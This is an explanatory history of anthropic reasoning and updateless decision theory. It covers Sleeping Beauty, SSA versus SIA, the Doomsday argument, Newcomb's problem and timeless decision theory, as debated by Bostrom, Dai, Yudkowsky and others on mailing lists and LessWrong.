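# Anthropic reasoning and updateless decision theory: the exchange between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong

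## The two groups and the two problems they brought together

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and occupy a particular place among all actual and possible observers. It came out of cosmology and the philosophy of probability. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of online arguments about how an artificial agent should choose, is an account of rational choice in which an agent follows the plan it would have picked before learning anything, including that it exists. Much of the work connecting the two came from a small circle of people around Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Singularity Institute in California, who argued with one another on mailing lists, at workshops and mainly on the website LessWrong.

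The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to research large questions about humanity's future, with three years of funding from the James Martin school at Oxford. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years the staff consisted of the director and three salaried researchers, who sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Bostrom already specialised in anthropic reasoning before he founded the institute. AI became a main subject there only around 2011, the year FHI hired Stuart Armstrong to work on AI safety. The institute closed in 2024.

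In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He worked on AI systems that could improve themselves, and on how to make such a system friendly to people. He already had a link with Oxford in 2006, when he wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* for a volume that Bostrom was co-editing. In 2008 he spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk.

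LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006 as a group effort to understand and correct errors of judgement. Anders Sandberg counts the blog among FHI's outreach and calls it a seed of LessWrong. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from the month of the launch, also described the blog as part of the institute, and listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson among the people behind it. FHI had only loose control of the blog, though. According to Overcoming Bias' *About*, the supporting organisations paid nobody to write, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new sister blog, where Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published updateless decision theory the same year. When Armstrong later posted a theory of anthropic choice there, he thanked people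 from both groups, including Bostrom, Sandberg and Toby Ord at Oxford, as well as Dai, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom introduces observation selection effects, the biases that arise because all evidence requires someone in a position to have it. He compares them to the effect of a fishing net that catches only some of what is in the water, so anyone who judges the lake by the catch must allow for the net. Correcting for these biases often involves self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when you are rather than what the world is like. Bostrom (2006) points out in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* that someone could know exactly which possible world is real and still not know which of two indistinguishable people in it she is.

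The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Robert Stalnaker, who had heard of similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave the problem its name, and *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought it to philosophers' attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this beforehand, but the wakings feel exactly alike. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

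*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) describes a variant of Sleeping Beauty that uses copying instead of amnesia. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin and creates either one person or two, in separate dark rooms. The person in the first room has a black beard, and the person in the second, if there is one, has a white beard. Bostrom's machine creates two people on heads. Armstrong's later version creates two on tails, which matches Sleeping Beauty, and the numbers below follow Armstrong. An important difference from Sleeping Beauty is that Beauty existed on Sunday and could form an expectation about the coin, whereas nobody in the incubator's world existed before the toss.

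### Two rules for placing yourself

Most answers to these puzzles follow one of two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you treat yourself as a random member of. Bostrom motivates the rule in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of the same book, with a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety of them in cells painted blue on the outside. A prisoner who cannot see the paint should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if everyone bets accordingly, ninety of them win. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. The two rules give the same answer in the dungeon because the number of prisoners is fixed, but different answers when the number of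 observers depends on what you are unsure about.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works through the Sleeping Beauty case. SSA gives each world the probability an outsider would, 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and divides it equally among the observers in that world. The single waking in the heads world therefore gets 1/2, and the two in the tails world get 1/4 each. SIA weights each of the three possible wakings by the probability of its world, which is 1/2. The weights add up to 3/2, and dividing by that total gives each waking a probability of 1/3.

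| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, on waking | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row uses the rule for conditional probability, dividing the probability of "heads and Monday" by the probability of "Monday". For SSA that is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. For SIA it is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. The incubator gives the same figures with "I have a black beard" in place of "it is Monday".

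Bostrom uses the incubator to show that you cannot consistently answer 1/2 both before and after you see that your beard is black. A white beard would have told you for certain that there were two people, and so that the coin had landed tails. If one possible finding would raise the probability of tails, the other must lower it, so a black beard has to count as some evidence for heads. Armstrong describes the whole dispute as a conflict between three things people want but cannot all have, which are to answer 1/2 on waking, to answer 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, and to update in the normal way.

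Elga argued that Beauty's probability for heads should be 1/3 when she wakes, not 1/2. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, nobody has tossed the fair coin yet, and 1/2 seems the only sensible probability for heads. That makes "heads and Monday" as probable as "tails and Monday". The two tails wakings are also equally probable, because Beauty cannot tell them apart, so each of the three possible wakings has probability 1/3. David Lewis replied that Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so she learns nothing on waking that could move her from 1/2. But on his view, if Beauty is told that it is Monday, she must be two-thirds sure that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will come up heads.

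Elga's answer has a problem too. Bostrom imagines a version in which tails leads to a million extra wakings instead of one. By Elga's reasoning, Beauty should then give heads a probability of 1 in 1,000,002 when she wakes, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Bostrom rejected both answers and proposed a hybrid of the two.

A thousand runs of the experiment will produce about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. A Beauty who always guesses tails is right at two-thirds of her wakings and in half of the runs. Counting her successes does not settle the dispute either, because the dispute is largely about which of those proportions a probability should match.

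The label SIA has caused some confusion because Bostrom and Armstrong use it differently. Bostrom's SIA is only the claim that your existence favours hypotheses with many observers. Applied to the incubator, it doubles the weight of the two-person world, which lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises that of tails to 2/3. It doesn't determine which of the two people you are, so Bostrom also needs SSA to split the 2/3 equally between the rooms. Armstrong uses SIA to mean a single rule that does both steps, and notes that Bostrom would have called it SIA combined with SSA. Armstrong's usage is more common.

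SSA also requires choosing a reference class, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose you find yourself in the first room of the incubator experiment. SSA gives heads a probability of 2/3 if tails would put a second man in the other room, but 1/2 if tails would put a rock there, because you could never have found yourself being the rock. Rocks are easy to exclude, but Bostrom leaves harder cases open at this stage, including chimpanzees, people who have never heard of the experiment, and superintelligent computers.

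The answer to Sleeping Beauty also depends on the reference class. Bostrom's later analysis treats each stretch of waking experience as a separate observer. If Beauty's class contains only the wakings she cannot tell apart, the probability of heads is 1/2. If the class also includes Sunday before the experiment and Monday afternoon once she knows the day, one of her three moments on heads is an indistinguishable waking, compared with two of four on tails. Weighing 1/3 against 1/2 gives heads a probability of 2/5. Adding a great many outside observers to the class makes the share of indistinguishable wakings about twice as large on tails as on heads, which pushes the probability of heads towards 1/3. Under SIA the choice of class makes no difference, provided it includes everyone you might be, because a bigger class increases a world's weight by the same factor as it reduces your share of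 that world.

### Newcomb's problem

None of this yet says what Beauty should do. The usual starting point for that is expected utility. For each act, you multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability if you perform the act, and add up the results; the best act has the highest total. In symbols, with A for an act and S for a state of the world,

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S).

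The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the "if" in the formula can be read in two ways: as how strongly your act indicates a state, or as how far it brings the state about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first reading, so you choose the act that would give you the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second, so you choose the act with the best expected effects.

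This usually makes no difference, but it does in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face an opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. On LessWrong the predictor is usually a being called Omega, which Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes as an alien.

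| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and utility equals money. An evidential decision theorist treats taking one box as strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than about 50.05% of the time.

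A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the money is either already in the box or not. Nothing you do now changes the probability p that it is there, so taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

One-boxers object that they leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrational people. Some of them concede that if you saw the problem coming, it would be rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer beforehand, but they insist that taking one box is still a mistake at the time of the choice. That position is awkward for anyone designing an agent from scratch, since the designer always chooses before the agent faces the problem.

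### Where the problems meet

The same split appears without a predictor when two people who think alike face a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two isolated players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the players are psychological twins, and each knows that the other reasons the same way, one player's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate but has no effect on what the other does. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates, while a causal one refuses.

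Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are nearly exact copies of each other, as are the two people in the incubator. An agent with copies therefore has to decide what to believe about its own position and whether to treat its choice as its copies' choice too. A bet shows how these two decisions interact. At each waking, someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and she cares about her total winnings over the experiment. What is the most she should pay for each ticket?

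With SIA and CDT, tails has probability 2/3 and she considers only the ticket in front of her, so her limit is about 67 cents. With SSA and EDT, tails has probability 1/2, but she expects to buy twice on tails. Her expected gain at a price of x dollars is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, which is positive when x is below 2/3, so her limit is again about 67 cents. SSA with CDT gives a limit of 50 cents, while SIA with EDT gives 80 because the extra waking counts in both the probability and the payoff.

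Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist using SSA usually acts the same way as a causal decision theorist using SIA, so nobody can work out Beauty's view of probability or her decision theory from her behaviour alone. She would also set a price of 67 cents on Sunday, before she could be unsure which waking she is in.

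## 1996 to 2008: Bostrom's theory of observation selection and the early mailing-list debates

Wei Dai, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about copies and probability in September 1997, eight years before Bostrom founded FHI and more than eleven before LessWrong opened. Dai had just joined the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life, and sent it a puzzle about copying. Twelve years later, he recalled the thread in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky 2009) and remarked that they were still trying to solve the puzzle.

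### The copying question

In Dai's puzzle, an experimenter gives a volunteer a sleeping pill and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she makes an exact duplicate of him and wakes the two in separate, identical rooms; if tails, she wakes him alone. She asks everyone who wakes for the probability that he is the clone and the probability that the coin landed heads. She then tells the original that he is not the clone and asks him again for the probability of heads. Heads adds the extra person here, much as tails adds the extra awakening in Sleeping Beauty. Dai saw two sets of answers that might be right, which match those given by SSA and SIA.

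| | Set A (SSA) | Set B (SIA) |
|---|---|---|
| You are the clone | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, on waking | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning you are the original | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, chose set A. The volunteer learns nothing about the toss on waking, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2, and it drops to 1/3 once he learns that he is the original. In the same thread, Hal Finney (1997), a regular on the list, reached similar figures by imagining the experiment repeated over six tosses. He put everyone who came out of one round through the next and averaged what each person had seen.

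In his reply, Dai (1997) preferred set B and began his argument with the original's answer. Suppose someone tells you that you are not a clone, but that they would have boiled a glass of water while you slept if the coin had landed heads. You would still give heads a probability of 1/2, and Dai thought that making a duplicate in another room should matter no more than boiling the water. That would make "heads, and I am the original" as probable as "tails, and I am the original". The rest of his derivation matches the one Elga published for Sleeping Beauty three years later. It gives a probability of 1/3 to each of those two possibilities and to being the clone.

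Yudkowsky's second message offered a different comparison. He tosses coin A, and if it lands heads he tosses coin B, and if that also lands heads he gives you $20. You did not get $20, so the probability that coin A landed tails is 2/3. On this view, being the original is like missing the $20, which is certain after tails but has only a one-in-two chance after heads. The comparison treats being the original as a matter of luck, whereas Dai's glass-of-water example does not, since an original wakes up whichever way the coin falls.

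Dai then used a bet to make his argument. An original who gives heads a probability of 1/3 should think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. But there is an original in every run, and the coin lands heads in half of them, so the experimenter makes an average of 75 cents a run. In the same message, Dai asked Yudkowsky about the cases in between. If a perfect clone makes the answer 1/3 and boiling water makes it 1/2, what is the answer for a clone with a 10% defect, or one that dies straight after waking?

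Copying also seemed to offer a way to improve your luck. In a later message, Finney (1997) imagined betting on a thousand-to-one longshot and arranging to have a million copies of yourself made overnight if you won. He asked whether you would wake up convinced that you had won. Yudkowsky built his 2009 post around the same kind of lottery.

### Bostrom joins the thread

Bostrom joined the thread a few days after it began. In his first message, which Dai quoted in reply, he connected the puzzle with the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably die out sooner than we think. He had a paper on the argument and asked for ideas about the reference class. Dai answered that the class was obvious in the copying problem because it contained only your potential clones. He added that if set B was right, something like the self-indication axiom, their name then for SIA, also applied.

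Bostrom thought that axiom "very dubious". In his first long contribution, Bostrom (1997) used a thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie, in which God tosses a coin in an empty universe and creates ten people on heads or one on tails. If nobody else exists, Bostrom saw no reason to favour heads. He thought there would be a reason if the universe also held outsiders, people whose existence did not depend on the coin. With a thousand outsiders, the people created by the toss make up about 1% of everyone if the coin lands heads and about 0.1% if it lands tails, so someone who learns that they were created by the toss should favour heads by nearly ten to one.

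Dai replied that outsiders were a distraction. If you draw a ball from an urn and learn that it is not red, he argued, the number of red balls in the urn makes no difference. He put the odds at exactly ten to one, however many outsiders there were. Bostrom answered that Dai had assumed the axiom they were arguing about. He wrote that it would be "wonderful" to believe the axiom, because it would refute the Doomsday argument. But the axiom also seemed to imply that, before knowing anything about the world, you should be certain that there are infinitely many observers.

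In January 1998 Dai started his own mailing list, the "everything" list, to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his announcement, he recommended Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* as one basis for discussion. One proposed topic was whether someone who has not yet observed anything should expect many observers to exist, perhaps infinitely many.

Bostrom took part there too, and in April 1998 he and Dai discussed what it could mean to choose if every universe exists. Normally the effects of a choice are the events that would not have happened without it. But Dai wrote, in a passage quoted in Bostrom's reply, that there is no alternative collection of universes in which you choose differently. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be. When the subject came up again on the Extropians list in 2003, Yudkowsky suggested an answer, which Dai quoted. Even if every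 experience occurs somewhere, the frequency of happy experiences relative to unhappy ones still depends on what people choose, provided that frequency can be defined.

### The Doomsday argument

Bostrom developed his side of the debate in his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), and then in *Anthropic Bias*. In the book's acknowledgements, he singles out Dai, Finney and Robin Hanson, but not Yudkowsky, for their help.

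The Doomsday argument, which Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter had put forward, takes up a good part of the book. Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live: 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on gives the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger 95%. Your birth rank, your place in the order in which humans are born, is about 60 billion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having that particular rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total. By Bayes' theorem,

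P(200 billion, given your rank) = (0.05 × 1000) / (0.05 × 1000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98.

A 5% chance of an early end has become 98%. The same arithmetic applies to an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million. If you draw ball number 7, you should be almost certain that the urn holds only ten.

How much the doomsday argument should lower your confidence in a long future depends on how confident you were to begin with, and someone who starts out confident enough can stay fairly confident. Leslie saw the argument as a reason to work harder at preventing extinction. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that the effect shrinks if you consider a wider range of possible totals for the human population across all time, but Bostrom found that in their own example the expected total still falls from 994 billion to 562 billion. Everyone always knows roughly when they live, but Bostrom thought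 this mattered only if they had already taken it into account when estimating humanity's prospects.

He rejected many such objections but did not accept the argument. He thought it rested on treating yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and he did not think anyone had shown that you must do this.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA is a quick way to avoid the Doomsday argument's conclusion. A world with 200 trillion people gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion, so you multiply its weight by a thousand before you consider your rank. You then divide it by a thousand to account for your rank, which returns you to 5% and 95%. The two factors cancel exactly whatever the numbers. According to the notes in Bostrom's *Preprint archive*, several critics of the argument had arrived at SIA independently, some without saying so.

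Bostrom objected that SIA gives strange results when you don't know your rank, because nothing then cancels the extra probability it gives to worlds with more observers. His example is set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, with a trillion trillion observers (10^24) in the first and a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) in the second. Physical considerations favour neither, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. The second universe has a trillion times as many observers, so by SIA the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

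Bostrom thought this plainly unreasonable, and saw no relevant difference between the philosopher's reasoning and using SIA in the incubator. The Doomsday argument cannot justify the philosopher's reasoning, because other species may have lived before us, so we know our rank only among humans and not among all observers.

Not everyone found the example decisive. The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA in 2002 and accepted the philosopher's conclusion. The following year Bradley Monton argued that Doomsday reasoning works even for people who do not know their birth rank, which would remove the problem. Bostrom replied that Monton's argument relied on the fact that we come from a particular region of the universe. Everyone comes from some region, so everyone would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever they observed.

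### Lazy Adam, UN++ and Quantum Joe

Bostrom criticized SSA just as strongly. In one of his thought experiments, Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Under SSA, Adam can then rest and expect the deer to come.

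Suppose the deer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, and a child would lead to two billion people in all. If the deer appears, Adam and Eve are the only people who will ever exist, so Adam was certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't, his chance of being one of the first two was one in a billion. Multiplying each of these chances by the prior probability of that outcome shows that the deer is about 100,000 times more likely to appear than not. Under SSA, Adam can therefore be almost certain that it will appear.

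Bostrom denied that SSA implies Adam can summon deer by planning a family. Adam's resolution is evidence that the deer will come, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause them to come. Because we know that billions of people came later, we can say that Adam would almost certainly have gone hungry if he had tried this. He would have reasoned correctly from what he knew and still reached a false conclusion. Bostrom didn't count that against SSA, because any probabilistic rule misleads people in very unusual positions, such as being one of the first two humans.

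That defence is harder to accept if we could put ourselves in Adam's position. Bostrom imagines an all-powerful world government in 2100, UN++, which learns that human settlements are threatened by a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by a huge factor. If UN++ is certain to carry out the plan, SSA makes it rational to expect that the bursts will not happen.

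Bostrom replied that we may have the power to set up such a plan, and strong reason to think that the bursts would fail if we did, without having any power over the bursts. He added that anyone who accepts SSA should think it extremely unlikely that the plan will ever go ahead. For that to happen, either the bursts would have to fail against all the odds, or we would have to be among the very first of an astronomical number of people.

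In the last case, SSA gives a different probability from physics. Joe, who is alone in the cosmos, builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of one in ten. Unless it comes up 0, a second machine will make ten thousand clones of him. By the same reasoning as Adam's, Joe should be about 99.9% sure of a 0. Yet he knows the objective chance is 10%, and David Lewis's Principal Principle, a widely held rule, requires a person's confidence in an event to match its known chance. Bostrom pointed out that the rule makes an exception for people with certain kinds of extra information about the outcome, and he argued that Joe's knowledge of his own place in history is one of them.

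### Causal choice and the Meta-Newcomb problem

In the book, whether UN++ should adopt the plan depends on which decision theory it follows. An evidential decision theorist would adopt it, since adopting it is evidence that the bursts won't happen. A causal decision theorist would adopt it only if the plan would really prevent them. If a long run of failed bursts would itself be a sign that UN++ has some strange causal power, the government can't know whether it has the power until it knows what it will decide. Expecting to adopt the plan gives it reason to think the plan works, while expecting not to gives it reason to think the plan useless, so it ends up choosing whatever it first guessed it would choose.

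Bostrom published the Meta-Newcomb problem in *Analysis* in 2001 and reprinted it in the book. The boxes and prizes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the opaque box called box B, but the predictor may not have acted by the time you choose. About half the time he decides whether to fill box B in advance, based on a prediction of your choice. Otherwise he waits to see what you take before deciding.

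A second being, the Metapredictor, reliably predicts both you and the predictor. She tells you that either you will take both boxes and the predictor will act after you, or you will take only box B and he has already acted.

An evidential decision theorist takes only box B and gets a million dollars. A causal decision theorist has no stable choice. If she expects to take both boxes, she must conclude that the predictor is waiting to see her choice before filling box B. Her choice will then cause the box's contents, so it is better to take box B alone. But if she expects to take box B alone, she must conclude that the contents are already fixed, so it is better to take both.

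Bostrom offered no solution, and he did not take the decision theory of UN++ any further. Both cases are a problem for an agent that works out its causal situation before it chooses, because what it should believe about that situation depends on what it will choose.

### Sampling moments instead of people

Bostrom had defended SSA against the charge that it implies magical powers, but he still found its conclusions about Adam and Joe deeply counterintuitive and wanted a theory that avoided them. He started by applying the sampling to observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole observers. Under what he called the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

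Bostrom went back to the incubator to show the difference. Everyone now spends one hour in the dark and one with the lights on, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. If there is one person, there are two moments, and in one of them the person knows he has a black beard. If there are two people, there are four moments, and still only one in which someone knows this. If all the moments belong to one reference class, someone who sees a black beard weighs 1/2 against 1/4 and gives the one-person world a probability of 2/3. The Doomsday argument and the story of Adam rely on the same shift towards fewer people.

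But observer-moments can belong to different reference classes. Suppose each moment shares a class only with others that have the same relevant information. Anyone who sees a black beard is then alone in their class in either world, so the evidence is equally probable in both, and the answer stays at 1/2, as it was in the dark.

Bostrom had earlier argued that you could not consistently give 1/2 both times. He got round this by arguing that by the later moment you have lost information as well as gained it, because "I am now in the dark" is no longer true. The ordinary rule for updating covers only gains in information, so he thought it need not apply.

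The general rule, which he called the Observation Equation, gives every possible observer-moment that fits your evidence a weight:

weight = (prior probability of its world) / (number of moments in that world that belong to your reference class).

The probability of a hypothesis is the share of the total weight that falls on moments in worlds where it is true.

Bostrom showed that the simplest choice of class, one that includes only moments you cannot tell apart from your own, is too narrow. Suppose two equally probable theories describe three rooms with one person in each. On the first theory, two of the three people have black beards, and on the second, only one does. You have a black beard, which should favour the first theory. If all three people are in your class, the weights are 2 × 1/6 for the first theory and 1/6 for the second, so the first gets a probability of 2/3. If only the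 black-bearded people are in your class, the weights are 2 × 1/4 and 1/2, so the theories remain equally probable.

Cosmologists would have the same trouble on a larger scale. In a big enough universe, every possible observation is made by somebody, even if only through a delusion. With the narrowest reference class, then, no observation could count for or against a theory of such a universe.

The right reference class therefore lies somewhere between everyone and your exact duplicates, but Bostrom's theory does not determine where. This let him call the Doomsday argument inconclusive, since a person today may reasonably use a class that leaves out people in very different positions. The drawback is that two reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree about humanity's future because they chose different classes.

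### Weighting observers by complexity

Dai had meanwhile been looking for a rule that needed no such choice, partly because of the problem of infinity. In an exchange with Bostrom, Dai (1999) pointed out that you cannot be equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers. The probabilities must add up to one, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. In a universe with infinitely many observers, some must therefore be given more weight than others.

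A second motive was the question of how to count minds. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, supposed that two computers running the same conscious program contribute twice as much experience as one. He then asked whether a second computer that only copies the first one's state after each step counts as another mind or as a recording.

According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, his answer originated in a message of 21 January 1999 in the same thread. It later became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is a way of making simplicity exact. If you feed random bits to a computer, the chance of entering a particular program of n bits is 1 in 2^n, so the outputs of short programs turn up far more often than those of long ones. UDASSA applies this to observer-moments. The weight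 of a moment depends on the length of the shortest programs that produce it, and every extra bit halves the weight.

Finney (1999), in the same thread, explained one problem this was meant to solve. A trivial program that counts upwards forever will eventually print every possible pattern, including one that matches your mind in every detail, and its simplicity raises the question of whether you are likely to be a product of it. Finney credited Dai with the answer that the program has to single out your mind as well as generate it. Finding one particular pattern among all possible patterns takes about as much information as writing the pattern down. In a universe with simple laws, describing the laws and then your location may take far less information.

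One difficulty for UDASSA was that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer language used. *Computability of consciousness* (1999), a message to the Extropians list, raised this objection to a similar proposal, arguing that in a suitably designed language even the author's couch could match Einstein's brain. In *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), Finney called Dai's approach fascinating and promising, but noted that it broke with the usual assumption that what a computer is made of makes no difference to the mind it runs.

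Dai came to doubt that all reality must be computable. In *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai 2005), he imagined aliens selling black boxes that can tell whether any computer program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do in general. If your prior covers only computable universes, you assign such a box probability zero, and no number of successful tests could persuade you that it works.

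### From probabilities to decisions

Even in 1999 Dai had mixed feelings about what the weights were for. He compared them, in a passage Finney quoted, to the odds in a card game. Once you have seen your hand, the odds of being dealt it no longer help you play, though they may help explain why you got it. Similarly, you already know who you are, though a large weight might explain why you are yourself and not some alien.

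Two years later, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) proposed doing without anthropic reasoning altogether. He started from the problem of reference classes and asked how a non-sentient machine could use a theory of everything. Most proposals exclude such a machine from the reference class, so it cannot treat itself as a random observer. Dai's machine is an oracle that someone has built to achieve a goal, such as increasing social welfare, by answering questions. It simulates all possible worlds and locates every significant instance of itself that is about to answer the question. It then needs only to compare what would follow from each possible answer across all those worlds, without working out which instance it is.

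Dai also argued that year that anthropic reasoning could not exist apart from a decision theory, because you could believe whatever you liked if your beliefs had no effect on what you did. He later said that beliefs should be useful for making decisions. Someone who thinks that probabilities should depend only on evidence and logic will reject this requirement, but it gave Dai a way to test rules when intuition could not settle which was right.

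The test did not always go as Dai expected. In June 2002 he posted a message titled *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, and about two weeks later he withdrew the claim. He had used the probabilities incorrectly because, as he explained in the retraction (Dai, 2002), he forgot to apply game theory. In his example, two copies of one person each choose between two options. The person wins a television and a stereo if both copies choose the first, or two televisions, one worse than the other, if both choose the second. The value of each prize depends on what the other copy wins, so a copy that considers only which position it is probably in, and what it would win there, can choose badly.

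By 2007 Dai had also turned against UDASSA. *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai 2007) describes a thought experiment in which someone's guess about a random event decides whether their survivors receive help. One outcome leaves ninety-one copies of the guesser, and the other leaves one. If the first outcome has a prior probability of one in ten, weighting by copies raises it to 91/(91 + 9), or 91%, which seems to favor guessing that it happened. But all the copies will make the same guess, and that guess helps the survivors only one time in ten. Dai would guess the other way because he cared about how much of reality contained the good outcome, regardless of how many copies of him were there to guess.

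Finney was not convinced. If the ninety-one were different people instead of copies, Finney argued, you would very naturally think you were probably in the larger group, yet you would still make the guess that gives the survivors the best chance. To Finney, this suggested that the thought experiment was flawed, because people can ignore a probability when choosing even if nearly everyone agrees it is real. This argument is compatible with holding anthropic probabilities as beliefs, but it gives less support to using them to make choices, since Finney concedes that the better choice means ignoring them.

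Dai explained in his 2009 comments that he had spent a lot of time in the early years trying to make sense of probabilities for what a person should expect to experience next, and had given up. He had decided that they should have no role in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves. The updateless theory he had just published used neither those probabilities nor probabilities about where you are now. He said he did not want to discourage others from trying, since he might have missed something.

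Dai also saw a drawback, because much of what people want is about what they will experience. If you expect someone to torture you in an hour, should you spend the hour making as many copies of yourself as possible, so that most of your successors escape? He thought people would have to find a way to answer that before they could rely on his theory to make choices.

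## 2009 and early 2010: from timeless to updateless decision theory

Dai published updateless decision theory (UDT) in August 2009, partly because he had little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish timeless decision theory (TDT). In July, Yudkowsky had told LessWrong readers that TDT handled Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but that explaining it would take a long series of posts. He said he would not make that a priority unless someone let him write it up as a doctoral thesis. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarised TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The Singularity Institute published a long paper on it the next year.

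### Choosing the output of a computation

TDT starts from a puzzle about arithmetic. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both down to the last transistor but have not worked out the answer, and someone reliable tells you it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might give each number a probability of 50%, but you would not give a probability of 25% to the Mongolian calculator showing the first number and the Neptunian one showing the second, because you know they will show the same number.

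A standard causal diagram, which uses arrows to show which events cause which, cannot represent this. If two events are correlated only because they share a cause, knowing everything about that cause should remove the correlation. You already know everything physical about how the calculators started out, so the diagram treats the screens as independent and gives the mismatch a 25% probability. To fix this, Yudkowsky added a node for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both screens. The node stands for a fact you don't know, not a physical cause, but your uncertainty about it behaves like uncertainty about a common cause.

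He then treated decisions in the same way. An agent using TDT regards its choice as the output of a computation, and expects everything else that runs the same computation to produce the same output. This amounts to a third way of reading the "if" in the expected utility formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if this computation outputs A) × U(A and S).

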